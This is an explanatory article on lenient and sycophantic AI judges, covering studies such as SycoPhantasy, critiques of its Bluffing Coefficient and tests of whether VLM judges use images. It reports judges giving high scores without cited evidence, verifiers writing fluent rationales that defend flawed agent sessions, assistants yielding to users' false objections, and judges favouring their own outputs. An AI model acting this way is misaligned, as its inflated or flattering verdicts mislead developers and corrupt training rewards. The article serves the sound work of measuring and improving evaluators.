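# Sycophancy in model-based evaluators: when AI judges give high scores without evidence

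## What automated judges do and what an unsupported high score is

Sycophancy in model-based evaluators is a tendency of AI models to give high marks without evidence when they grade other systems' work. The grader, or judge, is a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text and produces text. It may grade an essay, a picture, a search result or the log of an AI agent's session on a shopping site. A judge that decides whether an agent completed its task is called a verifier.

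Developers started using AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which works poorly when many different answers would be good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This measures agreement on which of two answers is better, so a judge could match human preferences and still score answers too high overall.

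Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the thing to grade, C is the context (usually a prompt with grading instructions, sometimes earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two into one input, P is the model, and E is the resulting evaluation, which can be a number, a label, a choice or a sentence. The judge therefore has no separate channel for evidence. If it is grading a picture, then the picture, the grading rules and any stray remark about who made the picture all arrive in the same input, and the model generates the score as text.

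### Three formats, a rationale and a use

In single-answer scoring, the judge grades each output without comparing it to others. A typical prompt, such as the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring a hundred outputs takes only a hundred calls, but the scale has no fixed reference points. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

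In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs side by side and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, so comparing 14 systems on one question takes 91 comparisons. Inflated scores have no direct counterpart here, because the judge can't name both outputs the winner, but the same weakness can appear as a failure to tell good outputs from bad ones. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B) compare search results of unequal quality, showing each pair in both orders. The models gave conflicting verdicts across the two orders on 24 to 45 percent of pairs, and picked the worse passage both times on only 4 to 10 percent.

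Reference-guided scoring gives the judge a correct answer or image to grade against. On ten maths questions, each tried in two orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but one example shows GPT-4 misgrading answers to a problem it could solve when asked separately. Judges can still make mistakes when they have a reference. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges reference answers to 400 trivia questions, and some, notably Llama-2 70B, misjudged many dummy replies such as "Yes" or "Sure".

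Many judges also write a rationale, which gives reasons for the score. Zheng and colleagues counted this as an advantage because readers can inspect the reasons. A rationale is grounded when the things it cites are in the image, text or record being judged. But even a grounded rationale is generated text, not a log of what caused the score. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) show verifiers writing fluent reasoning to defend plainly flawed agent behaviour.

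The harm from an unsupported high score depends on how the score is used. On a benchmark, it misleads readers of the ranking. Developers also use verdicts to filter training data, fine-tuning on the agent sessions that a verifier passes. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is the reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. In both kinds of training, the model learns the faults that the judge missed.

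### Whether the score is right and whether it is supported

In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) built a judging task that clearly separates these two questions. They generated a portrait from each of 173,810 written descriptions of fantasy characters, then had six small open VLMs score each match from 0 to 100 and give reasons. They did not filter out bad portraits, so only some match their descriptions.

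Suppose the description for a portrait calls for a woman with long silver hair, red eyes, leather armour and a scar across her left cheek. In each cell of the table below, a hypothetical judge gives the portrait a score of 90.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The portrait shows all four features. The rationale names them. | The portrait shows all four features. The rationale reads "a striking image that captures the character's spirit". |
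| **Wrong** | The portrait shows the hair, eyes and armour, and what looks like a scar. The rationale names all four. At higher resolution the scar turns out to be a strand of hair, and the portrait deserves 70. | The portrait shows a dark-haired man in a robe. The rationale reads "closely matches the description in every respect". |

An unsupported high score is one in the right-hand column, in either row. The upper right cell counts even though the mark there is correct, and people tend to object to this. If a judge wrote 90 under every portrait, its score would land in that cell whenever a portrait happened to be good, but the judge would be no use for finding the bad ones. The lower left cell holds an ordinary mistake that a careful person would make from the same picture.

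A vague rationale doesn't prove that the judge ignored the picture, since the picture may have influenced the score without showing up in the stated reasons. Shah and colleagues compare the score with the cited evidence, using a measure they call the Bluffing Coefficient. This tests how well the evidence the judge cites supports its score. Finding out what the judge actually used requires a different experiment, such as changing the picture.

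The separation also appears outside portraits. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked models whether Wikipedia articles were relevant to a query and, in a separate prompt, to extract the relevant passages, which human assessors had already marked. Llama-3.1-8B correctly accepted 90 percent of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection, but the passages it extracted supported those verdicts only loosely. With one set of worked examples, it extracted more than half the article in about 81 percent of cases, and on average people had marked only 52 percent of the text it extracted. Andrade and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a verifier approved an agent's answer that nothing in the agent's session record supported.

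### Counting errors on good and bad work separately

Given human labels, the correctness of a judge's verdicts is the easier property to measure, mainly with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, someone has to choose a pass mark before these rates can be calculated.

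Take 100 portraits, of which people call 90 good and 10 bad.

| | Good (90) | Bad (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 88 | 8 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 2 |

The TPR is 88/90, or about 98 percent, and the TNR is 2/10, or 20 percent. Overall accuracy is 90 percent, the same as a judge would get by accepting everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with 14 models judging feedback on students' faulty programs. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so the judges had high accuracy even though they caught little of the invalid feedback.

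The damage grows as the work gets worse. If g is the true share of good outputs, the share the judge accepts is

g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

When 90 of 100 portraits are good, the judge above reports that 96 are. When only 50 are good and the two rates stay the same, it reports about 89. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a judge that calls every answer correct and so reports a perfect score however many are actually correct.

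Judges can also be too strict. On irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100, Saha and colleagues found a TNR of only 30 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 78 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 61 percent of the relevant articles, while Llama accepted 90 percent. A high TNR may therefore only mean that the judge rejects too much. Neither rate measures whether a judge supports its scores with evidence, so a judge could have excellent rates on a particular set of portraits and still give reasons that cite nothing.

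### How "sycophancy" reached judges

The word "sycophancy" comes from the Greek *sukophantēs*, which joins "fig" and "show". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that its older sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, requires a human with motives.

In research on language models, sycophancy first meant deferring to a person. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways", a usage they credit to Cotra (2021) and Perez and colleagues (2022). They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often dropped correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested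 a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent (for Llama 2). To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses that people had ranked for training, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

Later work still treats sycophancy as a response to a user. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints. They found that giving in to a user's objection was largely absent from base models, which have had only their initial training on text, but present in every checkpoint with further training. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that take images, includes in sycophancy cases where a model reworks its reasoning towards a user's false claim instead of checking the claim against the image.

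One of Sharma and colleagues' experiments closely resembles judging. They asked assistants to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions, and added a line in which the user claimed to have written the text, or to like or dislike it. Comments on the same text were warmer when the user said they liked it or had written it, and colder when they said they disliked it. In this case, a person's stated wishes influence the assistant's grading. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) covers a similar case, since its definition includes excessive or unwarranted praise towards the user.

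Shah and colleagues removed the user entirely. Their judges received a portrait and a description, with nobody hoping for a high mark, and they called the result sycophantic when a high score came with little evidence. This usage keeps the older meaning's sense of approval without grounds but drops deference, at least as far as is visible. Shah and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on "safe" high scores because training on human ratings rewarded agreeable answers, but their experiment does not test this hypothesis. The term was already used loosely, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call sycophancy a "fragmented construct" in the subtitle of *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Whether the word suits judges depends partly on how they respond to social information. *Context Over Content* (2026) examines this by telling judges what their verdicts will lead to.

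### Other names for generous judging

Other researchers have found similar behaviour in their own fields and named it separately. The general term is leniency, a tendency to score work higher, or reject it less often, than it deserves.

| Name | Source | What the judge grades | What the name measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | Andrade and colleagues | Sessions of computer-using agents and robots | Average excess of the judge's verdict over the reference verdict, lopsidedness of the errors, TPR and TNR |
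| Agreeableness bias | Jain and colleagues | Feedback on student programs | A high TPR together with a low TNR |
| Overrating | Yu and colleagues | Relevance of search results | Share of items marked above the human label, and the average difference |
| Leniency bias | Thakur and colleagues | Short answers to trivia questions | Chance of a "correct" verdict in cases where the judge is not applying the criteria properly |

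These numbers are not interchangeable, and leniency bias is the most likely to mislead because it covers only part of a judge's verdicts. Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub> and otherwise answers "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, the leniency bias. They estimated P<sub>+</sub> at 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, a fairly small difference, but P<sub>c</sub> was 0.87 for Llama-3 and only 0.66 for Llama-2. Under those assumptions, the true negative rate (TNR) is P<sub>c</sub> + (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>+</sub>), or about 88 percent for Llama-3 70B and 66 percent for Llama-2 70B.

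A score one step too high on a four-step scale counts as overrating just as much as a score three steps too high. Gemma-3-4B overrated 62 percent of passages on the 2019 test set when it used the four-step scale and 38 percent when it could only label them relevant or not relevant. Yu and colleagues note that most of the errors were mild and that irrelevant passages rarely got the top score.

All four measures compare the judge's scores with an outside reference, either human labels or, for Andrade and colleagues, scripts that check whether the task was done. They can show that a score is too high, but they cannot identify a score that is correct but unsupported, because none of them uses the judge's rationale.

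Several better-known faults of AI judges can also produce undeserved high scores, but they are distinct from unsupported high scores. Hallucination is false content, such as a rationale that mentions a scar the portrait lacks, whereas an unsupported high score may come with a rationale too vague to contain anything false. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its position in a pairwise comparison. In tests reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Length bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with rephrased repeats, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher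 than their quality warrants. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues found it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and separated it from leniency by estimating how generous each judge was overall.

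## Comparing a score with the evidence the judge cites

Shah and colleagues introduced the Bluffing Coefficient in April 2026 and concluded from their portrait study that small judges bluff more than large ones. The measure is cheap to run and needs no human labels, so it will appeal to people auditing hundreds of thousands of judgments. But it compares only texts and leaves out the picture, which causes several of the problems below.

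### How the portrait study worked

The character descriptions came from CharacterHub, were 150 to 250 words long, and covered appearance, clothing and distinguishing features. Shah and colleagues chose fantasy characters because their descriptions list many details that anyone can check by looking. A caption like "a dog in a park" gives a judge little to cite, so a thin rationale for it would not show that the judge was at fault.

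Six open models each graded every portrait, producing a little over a million judgments in total. The models were LFM2-VL, Gemma-3, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3.5-Vision, LLaVA-1.6 and MiniCPM-V-4.5. The smallest, LFM2-VL, has 450 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size). LLaVA-1.6 has 7 billion and MiniCPM-V-4.5 has 8 billion.

The prompt required each model to explain its score "with specific references to visual elements". The reply was to give the score first, then the reasoning in under 40 words. Language models generate text in order, so a judge that followed this format chose its score before writing the explanation, and the explanation couldn't affect the score.

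A program then worked out which parts of the description each rationale mentioned:

1. It pulled the noun phrases out of the description, such as "golden skin" or "elaborate robes". These are the keyphrases.
2. It gave each keyphrase a weight by a standard method called TF-IDF, under which a phrase counts for more if few other descriptions contain it.
3. It compared each keyphrase with stretches of the rationale, using BAAI's *bge large en v1.5*. This is an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 0.75 or more counted as a mention.
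4. It searched the 50 characters before each mention for words such as "not", "missing", "lacks", "but" or "cannot see". If it found one, it counted the phrase as cited as missing. Otherwise the phrase counted as cited as present.

### The formula and three worked cases

The Bluffing Coefficient is

B = S − R<sup>+</sup> + R<sup>−</sup>

where S is the score divided by 100, R<sup>+</sup> is the weighted share of the keyphrases that the rationale cites as present, and R<sup>−</sup> is the weighted share that it cites as missing. A high B is supposed to mean that the score exceeds the evidence.

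In the earlier example of the silver-haired woman, the scar might have a weight of 0.4, the eyes 0.3, the armour 0.2 and the hair 0.1. The table shows three invented judgments.

| Judgment | S | R<sup>+</sup> | R<sup>−</sup> | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bluff:** scores 90 and mentions only the armour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Justified low score:** scores 20 and says there is no scar and no armour | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
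| **Repeated description:** scores 90 and lists all four features without having looked | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The formula handles the bluff well. The judge gave 90 and cited a fifth of what the description asked for, and B is high.

The justified low score wrongly gets an even higher B, although this judge found real faults, named them and marked the portrait down. This happens because the formula adds R<sup>−</sup> whether the score is high or low. Adding it makes sense when a judge lists faults and gives a high mark anyway, a pattern that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes in the grading of maths solutions.

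Some algebra shows how far this goes. Imagine an ideal judge that mentions every keyphrase, is right each time about whether the portrait shows it, and gives a score equal to the weight of the phrases that are there. Call that weight p. Then S = p, R<sup>+</sup> = p and R<sup>−</sup> = 1 − p, so

B = p − p + (1 − p) = 1 − p.

The ideal judge gets a B of 0 on a perfect portrait and 0.8 on a portrait that shows only a fifth of the description. For this judge, B measures how bad the portraits are, not how much the judge bluffs.

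Dropping R<sup>−</sup> would mostly fix the problem. The ideal judge would then get 0 on every portrait, the justified low score would fall to 0.2 and the bluff would stay at 0.7. But the measure could no longer distinguish a judge whose score doesn't reflect the faults it cites from a judge that cites nothing useful, since both would get 0.9 for a score of 90.

Changing the sign doesn't help with the judge that repeats the description. It gets the best B of the three because it could copy the features from the description in its prompt. To catch this, someone has to check the rationale against the picture, or remove the picture and see whether the score changes.

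Shah and colleagues checked for copying with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. No model scored above their threshold of 0.60, and they concluded that all six models write original reasoning. But a judge could hardly score that high without breaking the word limit, even if it copied everything it wrote. If a judge copied 40 words from a 150-word description, ROUGE-L in its usual form (which averages the copied share of each text) would be about 0.42. For a 250-word description, it would be about 0.28.

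### What the six judges did

For their main results, Shah and colleagues used cut-offs on the score and the cited evidence instead of a cut-off on B. They counted an evaluation as sycophantic if the score was at least 70 and R<sup>+</sup> was at most 0.30. B's faulty treatment of justified low scores doesn't affect these results, because a low score such as 20 can never qualify.

LFM2-VL, the smallest model, gave sycophantic evaluations in 22.3 percent of cases, or nearly 39,000 portraits. The rate was 8.5 percent for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 6.0 percent for LLaVA-1.6, the lowest of the six. LLaVA-1.6 also cited the most evidence, with an average R<sup>+</sup> of 55 percent. Shah and colleagues also counted justified low scores (with a cut-off of 40), which they called "honest critic" evaluations. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the highest rate of these, at 22.6 percent, and two of the six models gave almost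 none.

Shah and colleagues singled out the 100 portraits on which the models' scores differed most. The three below come from that group, so they don't represent the full set of portraits.

| Judge | Aurum Argentum | Vita Dei | Brume Noire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LFM2-VL | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemma-3 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
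| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description of Vita Dei calls for a 12-foot figure in flowing, nature-adorned garments, but the picture shows a person in modern formal wear. Brume Noire should be a shadow creature with several mouths, but the picture shows someone in dark clothes and sunglasses. A score of 95 or 100 is hard to defend for either picture.

The right score for Aurum Argentum is less clear. The description calls for a figure 142 feet tall with golden skin and elaborate robes. The picture shows a golden-skinned person of ordinary proportions, but a portrait with nothing in it for scale could hardly show that somebody is 142 feet tall. A reasonable person might give it 50, which would make the two zeros about as wrong as the 100.

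The study cannot settle this, because Shah and colleagues chose to measure cited evidence and did not collect human scores for the portraits. They call LLaVA-1.6 the most calibrated of the six judges, but calibration normally means that scores match some outside standard. They found that LLaVA-1.6 rarely gave a high score while citing little evidence. A judge could get that result by being accurate, writing fuller rationales or giving fewer high scores.

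The sycophancy rate is a share of all evaluations, not of the high scores alone, so a judge can have a higher rate simply because it gives more high scores. If two judges each cite too little evidence for a quarter of their high scores, but one gives a high score to 90 percent of portraits and the other to 40 percent, their sycophancy rates are 22.5 percent and 10 percent. Most of LFM2-VL's scores lie between 85 and 95, so most of its evaluations could count as sycophantic. Phi-3.5-Vision's scores cluster at 0 and between 75 and 90, and every zero lowers its rate. Comparing judges by the share of their high scores that lack evidence would be fairer.

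Shah and colleagues' range of 6 to 22 percent is similar to rates from studies of sycophancy in conversation. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon is robust, but the similarity is weak evidence because the two kinds of study count different things, and the portrait figures would change if the cut-offs were 80 and 0.20.

### What a 40-word rationale can show

A 200-word description probably contains 40 or more noun phrases. A judge can name perhaps a dozen features in 40 words, and only by writing a bare list. If all the phrases had equal weight, a dozen out of 40 would give an R<sup>+</sup> of 0.30, where the sycophantic range begins. So a judge that looked carefully at an excellent portrait, gave it 90 and mentioned the four or five most striking features could easily be classified as sycophantic.

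Yet LLaVA-1.6 averaged 55 percent. This may be partly because TF-IDF puts most of the weight on a few rare phrases. Loose matching probably contributed too. BAAI warns in the documentation of its embedding models that similarities tend to fall between 0.6 and 1, so a middling value doesn't mean that two texts are alike. Version 1.5, which the portrait study used, reduces this problem, but BAAI still advises choosing a threshold by looking at one's own data, and gives 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 as examples. Shah and colleagues used 0.75. At that threshold, "dark hair" may well match "silver hair", and the program would then count a contradiction as supporting evidence.

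The search for negative words also gives wrong results for some ordinary wording in short assessments, since it only checks what comes before a phrase. If a rationale reads "The golden skin is missing", the program counts the golden skin as present because "missing" comes after the phrase. If it reads "The robes are too plain, but the golden skin matches", the program counts the skin as missing because "but" comes shortly before "golden skin".

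The word limit lowers R<sup>+</sup>, which makes judges look worse than they are, while loose matching raises it. The net effect could differ between models, because a model that lists features will match more phrases than one that writes in general terms. Small models might have higher sycophancy rates partly because they write poorer explanations.

Shah and colleagues tried to validate the classifications by having two experts independently review 10,000 of the evaluations and say whether they agreed with each label. The experts agreed with each other 92 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, and 0.74 is a respectable value. But it doesn't show how often the experts thought the labels were right, because kappa counts it as agreement whether both accept a label or both reject it.

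The paper reports that the experts saw the description, the score and the rationale, but doesn't mention the image. From those three texts, a person can confirm that a rationale is vague or that the program missed a paraphrase, but not whether the portrait really had golden skin. No part of the validation seems to check that.

### Whether smaller judges bluff more

Shah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between a model's size and its sycophancy rate, with a p-value of 0.002, and recommend models of 7 billion parameters or more when reliability matters. The correlation is based on six points, one for each model. The large number of portraits makes each model's rate very precise but doesn't add points to the correlation.

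The result depends heavily on one model, LFM2-VL. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.71 and the p-value rises to about 0.18 (this is a recalculation, not a figure from the paper). The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining five models runs from roughly −0.98 to +0.46, so they can't establish the direction of the relationship. The trend also reverses among the largest models. MiniCPM-V-4.5 has a higher rate than LLaVA-1.6 despite being larger, although the paper's abstract calls LLaVA-1.6 the largest model.

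The six models also come from six families, with different training data and different ways of processing images. Comparing several sizes from one family would isolate the effect of size far better.

When Shah and colleagues used the average Bluffing Coefficient in place of the sycophancy rate, the correlation with model size was weaker, at −0.74, and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They suggest that the gap between score and evidence has causes besides size. The formula itself could be one, because every fault that MiniCPM-V-4.5 names raises its coefficient, and it is both the largest model and the most frequent honest critic.

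Other research gives some support to the weaker claim that less capable judges are more generous. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents grade one another's answers. The agents whose own answers ranked higher tended to give lower scores, with a correlation of −0.685. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the stricter judges were more accurate, or that the pattern holds beyond those 12 agents. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven VLMs graded conversations about images. The judges' average generosity ranged from 0.404 to 0.720, and the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of model being graded. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured its own work the most, by 12.9 points against an average of 2.6, but this is evidence of self-preference rather than leniency.

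Large commercial models find more faults than small open ones. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers written to help blind and partially sighted people. Each answer contained one of 12 kinds of planted failure, and the judge could name up to two kinds. GPT-5.4 included the right one 52.6 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9 percent. Five open models were right between 14.9 and 24.6 percent of the time, while two random guesses would be right about 17 percent of the time.

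MiniCPM-V-4.5 was one of the five, scoring 23.1 percent. Shah and colleagues had found that it appropriately penalised portraits that didn't match, but that strength doesn't seem to have carried over to this task. When Zhao and colleagues offered MiniCPM-V-4.5 a good answer and a padded version with the same meaning, it chose the padded one in both orders 80.3 percent of the time. The open models' scores don't neatly follow their size either. Kimi-VL-A3B, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, scored lowest, while the 4-billion-parameter Youtu-VL-4B reached 21.6 percent.

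Training a model to judge can matter more than its size. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) gave judges a correct chain of reasoning about an image and a copy with one planted visual error, then counted how often the correct version scored higher. The averages below cover four sets of questions, two of them very small.

| Judge | Type | Correct version scored higher |
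|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Commercial | 87% |
| VisualPRM-8B | Open, trained to grade reasoning | 85% |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Commercial | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | Open, general | 64% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Open, general | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open, general | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Commercial | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Open, general | 48% |

VisualPRM-8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores within two points of the best model in the test, which is also the newest. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the largest of the open models, comes last. *VisionQ* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its two models belong to the same family. The models had to choose which computer vision method had produced the best output on a given criterion, and the answer key came from claims in the papers that introduced the methods. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained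 as a judge with the options shown in every rotation of their order, agreed with the key 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the 26-billion-parameter model.

Neither study measures unsupported high scores, so they don't directly refute Shah and colleagues, but they suggest that parameter count is a poor guide to how well a judge handles visual evidence. LFM2-VL judged these portraits badly, and a developer would be right to avoid it for this purpose. But six models are too few to support the advice to choose models above 7 billion parameters. Testing the particular judge on a few hundred labelled examples would be more useful.

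### Other ways to check a score against its reasons

Later in 2026, other researchers used a second model to read the judge's rationale and compared it with the verdict. This avoids some problems with keyphrases, because a capable model can recognize that "The golden skin is missing" describes a fault.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies such a check to pairwise comparisons. A second model receives the question, both answers and the judge's rationale, and checks whether the rationale identifies a specific, substantive reason why the winning answer is better, such as a factual error in the losing one. "Answer A is more accurate" doesn't count. The check covers only cases where the judge picked the right answer, so a failure means that the verdict was right but the rationale didn't support it. A rationale that cites four or five specific features would pass even if it didn't cover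 all of a long description.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's reasons support its verdict at all. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria, then used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether each critique supported the verdict. This test correctly counts a justified low score as consistent.

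Their results also show why consistency isn't enough. In seven of eight settings, verdicts and reasons agreed more often when the judge gave its verdict first. But compared with judges that wrote their reasons first, these judges accepted more of the good answers and rejected fewer of the bad ones, so their TNR was lower. (A majority vote of three stronger models, not people, determined which answers were good or bad.) The portrait study also asked for the score first, so a good fit between score and rationale there might mean only that the model was good at justifying its score.

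A reader that sees only text still can't tell whether a feature is in the picture. *VisExMEM* (2026) splits a caption into small claims that someone could check by eye, then looks for evidence of each claim in the image. For Aurum Argentum, the golden skin, the robes and the great height would become separate claims. The picture would support the golden skin but probably not the height, so the result should land somewhere between 0 and 100. Repeating the description in the rationale wouldn't raise the score, because each claim needs evidence from the image. The method still depends on a model to decide what the image shows. If that model mistakes a strand of hair for a scar, it will report support for a feature that isn't there.

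## Whether the judge uses the image

A judge can copy its reasons from the description, so researchers test whether it uses the image by changing the image, most simply by removing it, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Removing the picture

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, did this with pairwise comparisons. Each item has a picture, a question about it, two answers and a label for the answer that people preferred. The judge chooses between the answers once with the picture and once without it. The Image Reliance Score (IRS) is

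IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image,

where accuracy is the share of items on which the judge agrees with the human label. Zou and colleagues used two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs of answers written by six VLMs. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, all of which had caused errors in several smaller models.

| Judge | Accuracy with image, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Accuracy with image, VL-RewardBench | IRS, MLLM-as-a-Judge | IRS, VL-RewardBench |
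|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 61.12 | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92 | 56.25 | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | 59.46 | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 44.76 | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 48.83 | −1.01 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 | 56.01 | −0.13 | 1.88 |

Adding the image never raises a judge's agreement with people by more than about 4 points, and two models did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues present these results under the heading "Judges Are Nearly Blind to Images", which overstates them. The results are still odd, because GPT-4o agreed with people on 65.46 percent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without the images, so it must have relied on something in the text.

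### Preferring the answer that says more

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a park bench and the question asks for the name of the park. Answer A says that the picture doesn't show the name. Answer B gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred A, but the judge chose B. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that no sign in the picture gave the name.

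They call this informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that says more, even when the image contradicts it. They measure it in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the question and both answers, without the picture, and picks the more informative answer. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, and to disregard correctness.
2. The pairs fall into two groups. In straightforward pairs, people preferred the more informative answer. In misleading pairs, they preferred the other one, as with the park bench.
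3. The bias is the judge's accuracy on straightforward pairs minus its accuracy on misleading pairs.

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy on straightforward pairs | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
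| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

All five judges got fewer than half of the misleading pairs right. Choosing at random would get half right, so these judges must favor the wrong answer.

In this benchmark, 32 percent of the pairs are misleading. A program that always picked the more informative answer would be right 68 percent of the time, more often than any judge in the first table, even when the judges see the picture. GPT-4o comes close to following that rule. It chose the more informative answer in about 82 percent of pairs, as calculated from its two accuracy figures, while people did so in 68 percent.

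When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, accuracy fell to around 55 percent. They consider this a better reflection of the judges' real performance, but that depends on how many of the pairs a judge sees are misleading. If only a tenth were, GPT-4o would agree with people about 79 percent of the time. Its 26 percent accuracy on misleading pairs is more useful to anyone who needs a judge to catch confident inventions, because it doesn't depend on how common those pairs are.

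More informative answers tend to be longer, so a preference for length could explain part of the result. To control for this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, and kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length seems to account for some of the bias but not most of it. The control is imperfect because padding also makes an answer more repetitive, which a judge may reasonably mark down.

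The grading instructions may contribute too. They tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and of these mainly accuracy requires looking at the image. A judge that rewards detail is therefore partly following its instructions. But people using the same criteria still rejected the invented park name.

It is less clear how often a judge picks the wrong answer when it can identify the right one. Zou and colleagues give several examples besides the park bench, and their proposed remedy, BIRCH, relies on the judge's ability to correct the answers before comparing them. But these examples don't show how often this happens, and the judge may make some of its errors on misleading pairs because it misreads the picture.

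### How much depends on the labels

The calculation treats the human preferences as correct, and even a small amount of error in them can look like bias. If the more informative answer is actually better in 75 of 100 pairs, and people mislabel 15 percent of all pairs at random, about 32 pairs will count as misleading, as in the benchmark, but 11 of those will be labelling mistakes. A perfect judge would then score 94 percent on the straightforward pairs and 65 percent on the misleading ones, for an informativeness bias of 29 points, which is almost exactly the figure for Phi-4-multimodal.

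Labelling errors can't plausibly explain GPT-4o's result, though. Almost three quarters of the labels on the misleading pairs would have to be wrong for a perfect judge to score only 26 percent on them.

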